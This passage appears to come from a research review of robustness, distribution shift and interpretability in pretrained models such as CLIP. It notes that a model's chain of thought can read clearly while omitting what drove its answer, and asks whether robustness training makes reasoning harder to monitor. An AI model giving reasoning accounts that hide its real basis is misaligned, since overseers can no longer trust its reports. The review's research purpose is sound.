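The trade-offs have the same basic structure in large pretrained models as in image classifiers. Training still minimises a worst-case loss, a model can lower that loss by becoming less useful, and it can rely on harmless cues instead of the features that matter.

Adversarial tests of CLIP can use the same l-infinity perturbation budgets on pixels as tests of other image classifiers, but text has no agreed equivalent. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trains a robust text encoder for CLIP and limits the distance between the original and altered text, using limits from 1 to 5. But inserting the word "not" is a small edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change almost every word and preserve it. A limit on changes to embeddings is no easier to interpret, because most altered embeddings do not correspond to any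 text. Robustness figures for language models therefore depend heavily on the attacks researchers chose.

Pretraining also makes it unclear which test data fall outside the training distribution. The thirteen datasets in the CARE experiments were absent from fine-tuning, but CLIP may have learned from similar pictures in pretraining. A drop in accuracy on them may therefore come from forgetting what was learned in pretraining rather than from failing to generalize to new data. Outside researchers often cannot inspect a language model's pretraining data, so they cannot tell which prompts are unlike anything in it. Waterbirds does not have this ambiguity, because it fixes the proportion of every pairing of bird and background.

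Researchers compute a saliency map from a network, whereas a chain of thought is part of the model's own output, and training can change it directly. A chain of thought can be easy to read and still leave out what determined the answer. Researchers also look for interpretable features inside language models, although superposition remains an obstacle. These features are a different kind of evidence from written reasoning.

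No study of a large pretrained model appears to measure all three goals in one controlled comparison. Nguyen and colleagues cover attacks and some distribution shifts, but their only evidence about internal representations comes from two-dimensional plots of 250 image embeddings. CARE's classes form compact clusters in these plots, which does not show what evidence the network used or whether people could understand it. OpenAI's overview of Astra covers resistance to jailbreaks, refusals of harmless requests and the monitoring of reasoning in one model. But it compares two finished products, so it cannot show whether training for robustness made the reasoning harder to monitor. It also does not test a defined distribution shift.
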